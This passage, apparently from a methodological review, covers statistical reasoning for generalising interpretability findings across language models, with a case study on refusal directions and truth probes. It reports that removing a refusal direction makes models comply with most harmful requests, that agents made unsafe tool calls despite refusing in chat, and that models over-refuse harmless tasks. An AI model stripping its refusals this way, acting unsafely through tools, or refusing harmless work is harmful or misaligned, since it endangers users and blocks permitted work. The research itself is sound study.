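*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) offers a different explanation, that Qwen had already seen the test problems during pretraining. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, gives the main evidence. When given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest in 54.6 per cent of cases, while Llama 3.1 8B did so in 3.8 per cent.

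Later work suggests that some of the apparent effect of model family came from differences in training data. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared two snapshots of one OLMo 2 model, one from the end of pretraining and one from slightly later, after the developer had switched to a curated mix with more task-focused text (mid-training). Mao and colleagues trained both snapshots on the same stored answers with the same random rewards, 16 times each. When the answers came from the later snapshot, accuracy on new arithmetic problems rose by an average of 2.9 points in the earlier snapshot and 13.7 in the later one. Memorisation could not fully explain the gain, because Mao and colleagues had generated the problems themselves.

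Random rewards can therefore help a model outside the Qwen family, at least at some stages of its training. The first experiments found that they worked on Qwen but not on OLMo, which wrongly suggested that the boundary lay between the two families. Model families differ in data, architecture and training all at once, so a comparison between them shows that some difference matters but not which one. Mao and colleagues could narrow it down because they held nearly everything else fixed.

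### What refits reveal

Refits hold even more fixed, so they can show whether a finding depends on chance in training. Comparisons between families cannot isolate chance because the families also differ in other ways. Trott used the largest public set of refits for models that predict the next token, which *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) describes. It has ten training runs for each of five sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million weights. The runs differ in starting weights and in how the training text is shuffled and divided.

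Runs of the same size with different seeds were similar by most measures, including accuracy and the results of probes for seven properties, such as part of speech and sentiment. But the models often gave different answers to individual questions. On two sets of science questions, agreement between seeds was about 0.5 by the end of training, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

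Two of the 50 runs were outliers, with unusual accuracy and sudden spikes in training error. Both were among the ten runs at the largest size, 410 million weights. A developer who saw such spikes would probably restart training and never release the model. A study of released models would then miss this kind of network, although the recipe produces it fairly often.

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, examined the internals of refits. They trained 26 configurations of small GPT-style transformers. Twenty-four had two, four or eight layers and varied in the number of heads per layer, whether they had MLPs, and the optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the weights). The team trained each of these 50 times, and the other two, GPT-2 small with each optimizer, five times each.

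To measure the stability of an attention head, they compared where it attends with where heads in other refits attend:

1. For each of 100 prompts, they recorded how much attention the head gives to every earlier token from every position, and computed the cosine similarity with the same table for a head in the same layer of another refit.
2. They averaged the similarity over the prompts.
3. They kept the highest average among all the heads in that layer, because the numbering of heads is arbitrary.
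4. They averaged this best match over all the other refits.

In a model with eight layers of eight heads, average stability was 1.0 in the first layer but fell to about 0.70 in the fifth. Other models with eight or twelve layers also had their least stable heads around the middle. The 0.70 is hard to interpret by itself, because attention is never negative and the score keeps the best of several candidates, so even unrelated heads would score well above zero. The difference between layers is more informative, and it suggests that universal circuits are less likely to be found among middle-layer heads. Stability also fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens, so a study with short prompts may overstate how well heads match.

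Bali and colleagues ablated heads one at a time and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. In later layers, the unstable heads tended to matter more, although the correlations were small and noisy. A researcher who reports only the heads that recur across refits may therefore omit some that matter for the model's predictions.

The choice of optimizer had a surprisingly large effect on the stability of heads. Bali and colleagues compared Adam, a standard optimizer, with AdamW, which also shrinks the weights slightly at each step. AdamW made heads clearly more stable in the eight- and twelve-layer models with MLPs and in all the models without MLPs, but hardly changed how well the models predicted text. Two laboratories could therefore train equally good models with the same architecture and data, yet find that circuits recur less in one set of models because of the optimizer,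 which a description of the model might not mention.

The residual stream was more stable than the heads with either optimizer. Heads may differ between refits while their combined output stays similar, which would favour claims about directions in the stream over claims about particular heads. However, Bali and colleagues measured the residual stream with CKA and the heads with cosine similarity, and these scores have different baselines, which weakens the comparison.

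All these refits are small, with at most 410 million weights. For *Universality of LLM mechanisms across scale and diversity*, Smith, Reddy and Schwab trained versions of a 1.7-billion-weight model that differed only in their starting weights, data order or data subset. The versions' outputs differed but became more similar over training. This is encouraging for larger models, but it does not show whether the versions' attention heads or circuits also became more alike.

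### What each added model can rule out

The table lists the competing explanations that each kind of added model can rule out, assuming that the finding recurs in it.

| Added model | Explanation it can rule out | What may still explain the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Another seed | A lucky set of starting weights or order of the data | Everything else in the recipe |
| Another size in the same family | Dependence on one width or depth | The family's data, or distillation from the larger model to the smaller |
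| The same architecture with another data mix | An oddity of one set of training texts | The architecture, tokenizer and optimizer |
| The same base model with another post-training recipe | A peculiarity of one developer's post-training | Whatever the base model learned in pretraining |
| Another family from the same laboratory | A peculiarity of one release | Data, tools and habits that the laboratory reuses |
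| A model from another laboratory | One laboratory's private practices | Shared web text, copied architectures and distillation |

When a finding does not recur, models that differ from the original in only one way are the most useful for finding out why. A failure in a model trained from another seed points to chance in training, because little else differs. A failure in another laboratory's model has dozens of possible causes. Models that differ in many ways are still best for finding out how far a claim extends.

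A team can guard against bias in its choice of models before it tests any. It should start from the dated list of models that its claim covers, group those that share a base model or a known teacher, and choose from the groups at random where it can. It should also set its rule for excluding models in advance, and later report the exact version of every model it tried. Dong and colleagues found that only 14 per cent of mentions of closed models from the three largest providers named an exact version, which leaves other teams unsure what to test. The problem is smaller for open-weight models, but a name such as "Llama 3" still covers several sizes and both base and chat models.

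### Spending a budget of eight models

Suppose a team has found a direction in one chat model that, when ablated, at least halves refusals. The team can test eight more models and is interested in two claims from the earlier list. The first is that at least nine in ten refits of the model have such a direction. The second is that most open-weight chat transformers available in December 2026 have one.

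| Claim | How to spend eight models |
|---|---|
| At least nine in ten refits | Eight new training runs of the same recipe, differing only in their seeds |
| Most current open-weight chat transformers | Six models drawn from six unrelated lineages at different laboratories, one larger model from one of those families, and one model that shares a base with one of the six but has different post-training |

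For the claim about refits, testing models from other families wastes money, because they are not in the population. Refits are hard to find, but the team could use the Pythia model with 410 million weights, which is available from ten training runs, and give each run the same post-training to make it refuse. If the team made its discovery in the original run, it should draw eight of the other nine at random. The sample will then contain at least one of the two outliers, which the team must keep. A run that never learns to refuse does not meet the condition of the claim, but the team should still report it. If this happens often, a model this small may be the wrong one for studying refusal.

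Eight post-training runs from a single base model would take much less compute. But all eight would start from the same pretrained weights, so comparing them could not show whether the direction depends on random variation in pretraining.

For the claim about current chat models, eight seeds of one model would be nearly useless, since they would all come from a single recipe. The team should first decide whether "most" means most models on its list or most lineages, because many models on Hugging Face are fine-tuned versions of a few base models. If it means most models, the result may depend largely on Qwen, and the team has to weight each lineage by its share of the list. If it means most lineages, six models from six lineages are a fair start and need no weights. The two counts can give opposite answers. If the direction is present in every Qwen model and in no other, it could be in most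 models but only one lineage of six.

The last two models should not count towards the prevalence estimate, because the team chooses them for their relation to models already in the sample. The larger one tests whether the direction is still present at a larger size in the same family. The one with different post-training tests whether the direction depends on how a developer taught the model to refuse. If one of the first six models lacks the direction, the team can choose both from that model's family, provided it set this rule in advance. The results may then show whether the whole family lacks the direction or only the sampled model.

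## Calculating what the tested models show

Suppose a team tests six chat models from six unrelated lineages and finds a refusal direction in all of them. The simplest way to calculate how common such directions must be is to treat the six models as independent random draws from the population. Real samples rarely meet this assumption, but the calculation gives researchers a baseline they can correct for related models, faulty tests and what they already knew.

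### When every tested model has the property

If the prevalence is p, one randomly drawn model has the property with probability p, and n independently drawn models all have it with probability pⁿ. If p is low, an unbroken run of successes is unlikely. By convention, statisticians reject any value of p that would produce such a run less than 5 per cent of the time. The lowest value they cannot reject solves pⁿ = 0.05, so

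lower bound = 0.05^(1/n)

For five models, the bound is the fifth root of 0.05, or about 0.55. If only 55 per cent of models had the property, five models chosen at random would all have it one time in twenty.

| Models tested, all with the property | Lower bound on prevalence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 22% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 8 | 69% |
| 13 | 79% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

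The 55 per cent figure is a one-sided 95 per cent lower bound. A team that calculated such bounds for many findings would place the bound above the true prevalence at most 5 per cent of the time. The probability that this particular finding's prevalence is above 55 per cent also depends on what the team knew beforehand, so it may not be 95 per cent.

For large samples, the bound is roughly 1 − 3/n, so it never reaches 100 per cent, and halving the share of possible exceptions takes about twice as many models.

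Six successes in six lineages give a lower bound of 61 per cent, enough to support a claim about most lineages. Eight successes in eight refits give 69 per cent, which is too low to support the claim that at least nine in ten refits have a refusal direction. Supporting that claim would take 29 successes in a row. Eight refits could still provide evidence against it. If nine in ten refits had a refusal direction, three or more of the eight would lack one less than 4 per cent of the time.

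If some tested models lack the property, the lower bound is the value of p that gives a 5 per cent chance of at least the observed number of successes. One exception among 13 models lowers the bound from 79 to 68 per cent. With one exception, a team needs 46 models rather than 29 to reach a bound of 90 per cent.

The formula is too cautious when the population is a short list and the team has tested much of it. Suppose a list contains 20 lineages, and the team tests 13 at random and finds the property in all of them. If three of the 20 lacked it, the team would have missed all three only 3 per cent of the time. If two lacked it, the team would have missed both 11 per cent of the time. The team can therefore reject three exceptions but not two, and conclude that at least 18 of the 20 lineages, or 90 per cent, have the property.

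### Laplace's rule of succession

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave a different formula in the eighteenth century. If k of n tested cases have a property, the probability that the next case has it is

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

By Laplace's rule, five successes in five models give 6/7, or 86 per cent, and 13 in 13 give 14/15, or 93 per cent. These figures are much higher than the bounds of 55 and 79 per cent because Laplace's rule averages all possible prevalences, weighted by their probability after the tests, whereas the bounds are cautious lower limits on the prevalence.

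Laplace's rule assumes that, before testing, every prevalence between 0 and 1 is equally probable. Under the same assumption, after n successes in n models, there is a 95 per cent probability that the prevalence is above 0.05^(1/(n + 1)). For 13 models this lower limit is 81 per cent, close to the bound of 79 per cent. The gap between 79 and 93 per cent is therefore mostly due to the first being a lower limit and the second an average.

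The 93 per cent is the probability that a single new model has the property, so it is too high for an auditor who needs a finding to hold in all of many models. Under Laplace's assumption, the probability that the next m models all have the property is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 13 successes, the probability that the next 14 models all have it is 14/28, or 50 per cent.

### Counting related models

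A study of refusal tested 13 chat models from five families, so they probably count for fewer than 13 independent models. Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several pupils from each of a few schools, and their usual correction is

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Here n is the number of models, m is the number of models per family, and r is the correlation within families. Two models from one family agree no more often than two unrelated models if r is 0, and always agree if r is 1.

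The 13 models average 2.6 per family. With r = 0.8, the denominator is 1 + 1.6 × 0.8 = 2.28, so the effective number of models is 13/2.28, or about 5.7. Replacing n with 5.7 in the first formula lowers the bound from 79 to about 59 per cent.

| Correlation within families | Effective number of models | Lower bound on prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 79% |
| 0.5 | 7.2 | 66% |
| 0.8 | 5.7 | 59% |
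| 1 | 5 | 55% |

The formula also shows that a team with money to test more models should choose them from new families. With r = 0.8, testing five more models from the same five families would raise the bound by less than one percentage point, to 60 per cent, while testing one model from each of five new families would raise it to 76 per cent.

This is an approximation, because the correction describes how much an average varies when all the families are the same size, and here it is used to estimate the probability of an unbroken run of successes. To check it, suppose the five families contribute four, three, two, two and two models, and each family has an 80 per cent chance of behaving like a single model, with its members otherwise independent. The exact bound under these assumptions is 61 per cent, close to the 59 per cent from the formula. If one family contributed nine models and the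 other four contributed one each, the bound would be 57 per cent.

A bigger problem is that researchers rarely know r. When all 13 models have the property, the results can't be used to estimate r, because models from different families agree as often as models from the same family. Researchers could instead estimate r from a graded measure, such as how far refusals fall in each model, but five families would give only a rough estimate.

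Larger studies can estimate the effect of model family with a mixed model, a regression that allows for variation between groups. For example, in *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026) studied what determines how well models solve mathematical problems in 15 languages. They included a separate term for each model family so that models from the same family would not count as independent observations.

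This method can fail when there are few models. *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* (2026), which examines how language models translate words with conflicting meanings, tried two analyses that let the effects differ between models. Both gave a singular fit, which usually means that the analysis is too complex for the data, and the study reported a simpler one. A singular fit does not show that the effects are the same in every model. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, warns that even when data are weakly clustered, the software can estimate the variation between clusters as zero.

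A team that cannot estimate r can report the whole range, here 55 to 79 per cent. Even 55 per cent may be too high, because it treats the five families as independent. If two of the five developers trained on the outputs of the same older model, the effective number could be below five.

### Why more prompts do not replace more models

Interpretability papers often run thousands of prompts on a few models and report very small margins of error. These margins usually describe uncertainty about the prompts, not about the models. This mistake, known as pseudoreplication, is treating observations that depend on one another as independent. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2025) lists it among the common failures of research on language models.

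In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark described a version of this mistake in language research. Ball, Chen and Herley (2024), in *Can We Count on LLMs?*, explain it with a thought experiment. Suppose people are equally good at a task with nouns and with verbs. One experimenter picks nouns and verbs at random and tests many people on them. Her nouns happen to be easier, so she finds a significant advantage for nouns. A second experimenter picks other words and finds a significant advantage for verbs. Both results are correct for the words tested, but neither is true of nouns and verbs in general. Testing more people on the same words would only make each result more certain.

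Statisticians call an effect fixed if the study covers all the cases of interest, and random if the cases are a sample from a larger population. Both experimenters treated their words as fixed but drew conclusions about all words, which Clark called the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Forster and Dickinson simulated experiments of this kind in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* and found that, in extreme cases, standard tests produced false positives at least ten times as often as intended.

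Ball and colleagues showed how the fallacy affects claims about GPT-4, now an old model. They asked it to count how often one word appears in a list made up of two repeated words, using 500 random lists for each condition. With lists of 15 items, GPT-4 was right 61.2 per cent of the time with one wording of the question and 88.6 per cent with another. With lists of 20, it was right 48.2 per cent of the time when the words were "mango" and "peach", but 29.6 per cent when they were "airedale" and "aspidistra". With 500 lists, the usual margin of error is at most about 4 percentage points, but it covers only the random choice of lists and not the choice of wording, which changed the result by 27 points.

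The same thing happens when researchers treat a few models as fixed and then write about language models in general. Suppose a team measures how far an ablation lowers refusals in k models, with q prompts for each. If the models and prompts are random samples, the standard error of the average effect is

√(B²/k + W²/(kq))

where B is the standard deviation of the true effect between models, and W is the standard deviation between prompts within a model. More prompts shrink only the second term. Suppose B is 20 percentage points and W is 50. Five models with 100 prompts each give a standard error of 9.2 points. Increasing the number of prompts a hundredfold, to 10,000 per model, lowers it only to 8.9. Keeping 100 prompts and testing 20 models lowers it to 4.6.

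*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) tested whether six Gemma and Llama models could tell words they had produced from words a user had given them. One analysis covered 72,000 answers, 12,000 from each model, and treated each simulated conversation as a participant. The odds of a correct answer were 2.57 times as high for the user's words, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2.48 to 2.66. That interval is a reasonable guide to how these six models would do on more questions of the same kind, but it is far too narrow for language models in general. If answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.1, the 72,000 answers would give as much information about the average model as about 60 independent ones. More answers from the same six models could not raise that number above 6/0.1, or 60.

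A shortage of models matters more when models differ more. Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues (2026), in *DEPART*, broke down the scores of seven models on 15 benchmarks covering 63 languages. On tests of understanding, the choice of model accounted for 66.7 per cent of the variance in scores. On reasoning tests, the largest share, 46.3 per cent, came from particular models doing unusually well or badly on particular benchmarks. These figures concern accuracy rather than internal findings, and seven models are too few to estimate them precisely. But they suggest that for some questions the choice of models matters more than everything else in the study.

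Treating models as fixed is appropriate when the claim is only about those models. Mandujano Reyes did so when ranking six models on 1,497 shared questions. An auditor who wants to know about one deployed model should also treat it as fixed and use as many prompts as possible.

### The debate over studies with two monkeys

Neuroscientists who record from monkey brains have long faced the same problem, because they can measure hundreds of neurons in each animal but usually study only two or three animals, for ethical and practical reasons. Fries and Maris (2021), in *What to do if N is two?*, quote a saying in the field: "One monkey is an anecdote, two monkeys are perpetual truth." They argue that a second monkey adds much less than the saying suggests.

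If researchers pool the neurons of two monkeys into one test, the result applies only to the neurons of those two monkeys. To draw a conclusion about monkeys in general, they must compute one number per animal and test across animals. With two animals, such a test is almost never significant. If a neuron's firing rate rises by 100 per cent in the first monkey, the result is significant only if the rise in the second is between 85 and 115 per cent. Even a much larger rise would make the result non-significant, because it would increase the estimated variation between animals.

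The other option is to run a test within each animal and count successes. Most interpretability papers treat models this way, and Fries and Maris use a formula for it that allows for false positives. If a test wrongly finds the effect in 5 per cent of animals without it, successes in two out of two animals give a lower bound of 18 per cent on the share of animals that have the effect. Three out of three give 34 per cent. It takes five successes in a row to show that most animals have the effect, and 30 to show that at least nine in ten do.

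Fries and Maris conclude that neuroscientists should usually publish results from one animal as a finding about that animal, and use five or more if they want to generalise. One animal is enough for an existence claim. In their example, seeing a single dog talk would be enough to show that a dog can talk.

In *The statistical power of three monkeys*, Laurens defends the traditional practice. He accepts the mathematics but thinks that the main purpose of a second animal is to rule out flukes, such as a misplaced electrode or a monkey with an odd way of solving the task. If 10 per cent of animals give an unrepresentative result, a study of one animal is wrong 10 per cent of the time. A study that requires two animals to agree is wrong only 1 per cent of the time but inconclusive 18 per cent of the time. Laurens recommends testing three animals and accepting whatever at least two of them show,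 which is wrong 2.8 per cent of the time and, in this example, never inconclusive.

Psarou, Katsanevaki and colleagues (2025) reply in *Would you agree if N is three?* that Laurens's result depends on his assumption that unrepresentative animals are rare. If 20 per cent of animals are unrepresentative in the same way, the two-out-of-three rule is wrong 10.4 per cent of the time. To keep errors below 5 per cent, at least 87 per cent of animals must be representative, but researchers who already know that can rely on a single animal. Without assuming that unrepresentative animals are rare, two successes in three animals give a lower bound of just 9 per cent on the success rate. Psarou and colleagues recommend reporting this bound with any result from two or three animals.

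For claims about most models, Fries and Maris have the better argument, since two successes could occur even if well under half of models showed the effect. But Laurens is right that a second model helps detect a fluke, because a finding that a team cannot reproduce in any other model may be due to an oddity of the first. The ethical reason for stopping at one monkey does not apply to open-weight models, where another test mostly takes computing time and labour.

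### Correcting for false positives

A test can find a property in a model that does not have it. Let α be the probability of this happening. In a population with prevalence p, the share of models that test positive is then p + (1 − p)α, because some models without the property also pass. Ince, Paton and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian inference of population prevalence*, solve this for p. If k of n participants test positive, the best estimate of the prevalence is

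(k/n − α) / (1 − α)

In one example, 24 of 30 people show an effect on a test with α = 0.05. The estimated prevalence of the effect is (0.80 − 0.05)/0.95, or 79 per cent. If all prevalences were equally probable beforehand, there is a 96 per cent probability that the true prevalence is between 61 and 91 per cent.

The same correction applies to lower bounds. For 13 successes in 13 independent models, it lowers the bound from 79.4 to 78.3 per cent if α is 0.05. The correction is much larger if the researchers searched widely. Suppose they try a direction from each of 20 layers and count a model as a success if any of them works. If each attempt has an independent 5 per cent chance of succeeding by luck, α is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent, and 13 successes in 13 models give a bound of only 43 per cent. As a specificity control, the team can repeat the whole search with random directions and use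 the share of searches that succeed to estimate α.

Tests can also miss a property, for example because the team used too few prompts or chose the wrong layer. Ince and colleagues therefore estimate the share of participants who would truly pass a particular test, which may be lower than the share who have the effect.

They prefer counting successes to testing the average effect, because an average can hide large differences, as it did in Choi and colleagues' retrained models. In one simulation, the true average effect was zero, but the effect was positive in some participants and negative in others. Of 50 participants, 32 had a significant effect, which gives an estimated prevalence of 62 per cent.

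Ince, Kay and Schyns (2022) say in *Within-participant statistics for cognitive science* that researchers can apply the method directly to deep neural networks. They show that successes in 4 of 5 participants, 6 of 10, 10 of 20 and 22 of 50 all give a lower limit of about 25 per cent. Researchers cannot use the method with a single participant. It also treats participants as independent, which is more reasonable for unrelated people than for models from the same family.

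### Adding background knowledge

All the lower bounds above use only the test results. Researchers often know more than that, and it can change the answer a great deal. Suppose that theory leaves two possibilities, which a team considers equally probable: either all models have a circuit, or half of them do. Five independent models all have it. If all models have the circuit, the probability of this result is 1. If half have it, the probability is 0.5⁵, or 1/32. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that all models have it is now

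1 / (1 + 1/32) = 32/33, or 97 per cent

The same five successes gave a lower bound of 55 per cent. This is consistent with the team's result, because the team had already assumed that the prevalence was either 50 or 100 per cent. The team's result is only as reliable as that assumption, as the table shows.

| Alternative to "all models have it", at even odds | Probability that all have it after five successes |
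|---|---|
| Half have it | 97% |
| Any share is equally probable | 86% |
| Nine in ten have it | 63% |

Testing five models is enough to easily distinguish a claim that holds for all models from one that holds for half, but not from one that holds for nine in ten, which would pass all five tests 59 per cent of the time. Against that alternative, it would take 28 successes in a row to raise the probability that the claim holds for all models to 95 per cent.

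The result also depends on the starting odds. If the team had given "all models have it" a probability of only 1 per cent, with "half have it" as the alternative, five successes would raise that probability to 24 per cent. If the five models came from one family and always gave the same result, they would count as one model, and the probability would rise from even odds to only 67 per cent.

In Norton's example of bismuth, background knowledge is so strong that one careful measurement nearly settles the matter. If researchers had an equally good reason to think that either all chat models or none have a certain circuit, testing one model would be enough. A good reason to expect a mechanism in other models can therefore support a general claim better than dozens of tests, but a mistaken reason can make five tests look far more conclusive than they are. A team that uses background knowledge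 should state its starting probabilities and show how the result changes under different ones.

### Models outside the sampled population

Every formula so far requires that the team could have drawn any model in the population. Suppose 40 per cent of the models a claim covers are closed, and 13 independent open-weight models all have the property. The bound of 79 per cent then applies only to the open-weight models. If nothing is known about the closed ones, they might all lack the property, so the bound for the whole population is 0.6 × 79 per cent, or about 48 per cent. Testing more open-weight models cannot raise it above 60 per cent.

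Future models are a more extreme case. *Beyond p values* (2016), a paper on statistical uncertainty, considers a survey that covers an entire population and so leaves no sampling uncertainty about the people in it. The survey can still be a sample of a hypothetical future population, but only if one can regard the present inhabitants as a random sample of it.

For language models, this is hard to justify. Developers deliberately change their data, architectures and training methods, often to remove the behaviour that researchers have studied. Even if a team tested every chat model available today and so knew the current prevalence exactly, its sample could not have included models released next year. Without further assumptions, the lower bound on prevalence among those models is zero.

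## Checking a finding across model families: refusal and truthfulness

The 13 chat models in the previous section's example are those studied in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which found in each of them a direction that affects whether the model refuses harmful requests. Researchers have since checked this finding on other models and kinds of prompt. They have done the same for probes that detect whether a model is saying something it represents as false. In both cases, the results held in most models at first, and the exceptions appeared when researchers varied the prompts or the method.

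### The original refusal result

Arditi and colleagues studied five model families from four developers:

| Family | Developer | Sizes (billions of weights) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Alibaba | 1.8, 7, 14, 72 |
| Yi | 01.AI | 6, 34 |
| Gemma | Google | 2, 7 |
| Llama 2 | Meta | 7, 13, 70 |
| Llama 3 | Meta | 8, 70 |

The team computed a separate refusal direction for each model. Removing it made the model refuse fewer harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

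If the 13 models were independent, the lower bound on prevalence would be 79 per cent, but models from one family probably count for less than independent ones. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), which studied behaviour rather than internals, found that refusal rates varied less within the Llama and Qwen families than between them. The difference was not statistically significant with so few generations of each family.

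### Refusal in other languages

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated the original English prompts into 13 other languages and tested Yi, Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models. In every model, removing a direction computed from English prompts also sharply reduced refusals in the other languages. In three models with 7 to 9 billion weights, removing a direction computed from German, Chinese or Thai prompts made the models comply with about 90 per cent or more of harmful requests in every language in which they normally refuse.

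Yoruba was the outlier. Even without any intervention, the three models complied with 57 to 83 per cent of harmful requests in Yoruba, so there was much less refusal to remove.

This study extends the finding to new languages but hardly to new models, because the four families come from the same four developers as before. The harmful requests were also translations of the sets that Arditi and colleagues used, so the study does not show whether the direction controls other kinds of refusal.

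### Whether one direction is the whole mechanism

The 13 successes support the claim that each chat model has a direction whose removal reduces refusals. To test the stronger claim that this direction is the whole mechanism, researchers have to compare different kinds of refusal within a model.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*. They collected prompts for 11 categories of refusal and computed a direction for each. The categories include requests for help with a crime, questions too incomplete to answer, requests that treat the model as a human being, and harmless requests that models wrongly refuse. If every refusal used the same direction, the cosine similarities between the directions would be close to 1. In Gemma-2-9B they were mostly between 0.4 and 0.6, and several pairs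 of directions were nearly perpendicular. Some of these differences could reflect the topics of the prompts, since each direction is the difference between the average activations for two sets of prompts.

When Joad and colleagues added the directions to the activations, nearly all of them made the models refuse more, whether or not the request was harmful. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal. For example, one led the model to stress that it is not human, and another led it to give moral objections. Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions act like a single control knob. This conclusion has two weaknesses. At the strengths they chose, the models usually refused almost everything, which would hide many differences between directions. And in Qwen-7B, the direction for incomplete questions barely worked. Refusals of harmful requests stayed at 50 per cent, and refusals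 of harmless requests fell from 50 to 47 per cent.

Removing the directions revealed larger differences between models. Joad and colleagues took a pool of prompts that the models had refused and counted how many refusals disappeared.

| Direction removed | Qwen-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most effective direction from one category | 74% | 39% | 14% |
| A direction computed from all 11 categories together | 87% | 70% | 81% |

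The second row suggests that different refusals share a large component in all three models. The first row shows that a team could find a strong or a weak "refusal direction" in the same model, depending on which refusals it averaged.

Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, compared correct refusals of harmful requests with over-refusals, in which a model declines a harmless task because the text sounds dangerous. For example, a model might refuse to say whether a violent sentence is positive or negative. They computed a separate refusal direction for each task, such as translation or finding keywords, and asked how much of each set of directions a single direction could capture.

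| Model | Refusals of harmful requests | Over-refusals | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.7% | 46.9% | 32.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.9% | 74.6% | 4.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 73.5% | 67.3% | 6.2 |

The percentages, including the 79.7 per cent, are shares of a set of directions, not of refusals. The results for harmful requests are similar in all three models. But over-refusals clearly differ from refusals of harmful requests only in Llama, and Maskey and colleagues say that this part of their finding is weaker in the other two models. They also intervened only on Llama, where removing the overall refusal direction lowered refusals of harmful requests from 65 to 20 per cent and over-refusals from 55 to 25 per cent. A study of Llama alone would have overstated how different the two kinds of refusal are in general.

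Models may also differ in the information they use to refuse. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) ran its main experiment on OLMo-3-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, using pairs of similar requests that the model judges differently in moral terms. Copying activations from one request to the other changed both the model's moral judgement and its tendency to refuse. Copying only the part of the activations that represents moral content reproduced 66 per cent of the full effect on judgement but only 24 per cent of the effect on refusal, no more than copying a single direction for harm did. OLMo's refusals thus seem to depend on whether a request looks harmful rather than on a wider moral assessment, although with 42 pairs the confidence interval for the difference included zero.

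In Llama-3.1-8B, the same procedure reproduced 79 per cent of the effect on judgement and 85 per cent of the effect on refusal, so Llama's refusals appear to draw on moral content much more broadly. Qwen2.5-7B fell in between, but with too few pairs for a firm conclusion. Removing the refusal direction lowered Llama's accuracy at moral judgement from 75 to 60 per cent, but OLMo's only from 75 to 73. Both models have a refusal direction, but an auditor would be wrong to assume that it has the same function in each.

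Refusals in GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model from OpenAI, also depended on the reasoning the model writes before its answer. When Reblitz-Richardson started this reasoning with an argument that the request was harmful, the model refused all seven harmless requests. An argument that the request was acceptable made it comply with six of ten requests it normally refuses.

OLMo's refusal direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with the closest equivalent in its base model, so most of the direction seems to come from post-training. This is also evidence against the earlier suggestion that post-training merely connects refusals to something the base model already represents.

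### Models in which removing the direction failed

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, tested the refusal direction in five models from five developers, including two developers not in the original study. They also removed a random direction as a specificity control. The table gives the share of harmful requests each model refused.

| Model | Developer | No intervention | Refusal direction removed | Random direction removed |
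|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R 7B | Cohere | 68% | 33% | 69% |
| Mistral 7B | Mistral | 49% | 33% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Meta | 69% | 62% | 69% |
| Qwen3 14B | Alibaba | 78% | 94% | 78% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Google | 66% | 100% | 68% |

Only Command R meets the earlier criterion that removing the direction should at least halve refusals, and it barely does. Removing the direction made Qwen and Gemma refuse more.

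These failures may be due to the test rather than the finding. Arditi and colleagues had accepted a direction only if removing it barely changed the model's predictions on harmless prompts. Gupta and colleagues chose the layer where harmful and harmless prompts differed most, and at that layer only Command R's direction passed this check. Some other layers passed in Qwen and Llama, so using one of those might have given a different result. No layer passed in Mistral or Gemma, but the team searched only between 35 and 85 per cent of the way through each model. The study therefore adds one success in five models, or one in one if we count only models whose chosen direction passed the check.

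Gupta and colleagues focused mainly on models that act through software tools, for example by sending money or changing a student's grade. Models that had refused a harmful request in chat still made unsafe tool calls when given the tools, in 10 per cent of cases for Command R and 52 per cent for Qwen. Lower activation along the refusal direction predicted these unsafe calls in all five models, with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.86. AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and below 0.5 the ranking tends to be backwards.

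Restoring the activation to its level in chat was much less reliable. It prevented 90 per cent of unsafe calls in Gemma but only 13 to 34 per cent in the other models, and in those it worked mostly because the models stopped calling tools at all. The direction was therefore useful for reading in all five models, but it was not useful for control in every model. A claim that "the refusal direction generalises" needs to specify whether it refers to reading or control.

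### Truth probes and negation

Truthfulness research began with probes. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of a linear truth direction to Marks and Tegmark's *The Geometry of Truth* (2023). If a model represents truth along one direction, a linear probe should separate true statements from false ones on any subject. But Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes trained on affirmative statements failed on negated ones, such as "Paris is not in France". In *Truth Is Universal* (2024), Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler described a two-dimensional truth subspace that could explain these failures. A probe trained only on affirmative statements can learn a direction in this subspace that does not work for negated ones.

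The layer matters as well. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) describes probes that were almost perfect on simple affirmative facts from layer 4 onwards. Between layers 4 and 10, the same probes classified negated facts almost exactly backwards. In the middle layers, they classified both kinds well. Two teams studying the same model could therefore disagree about whether a truth direction generalises if they used different layers.

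### Agreement across models, failure across datasets

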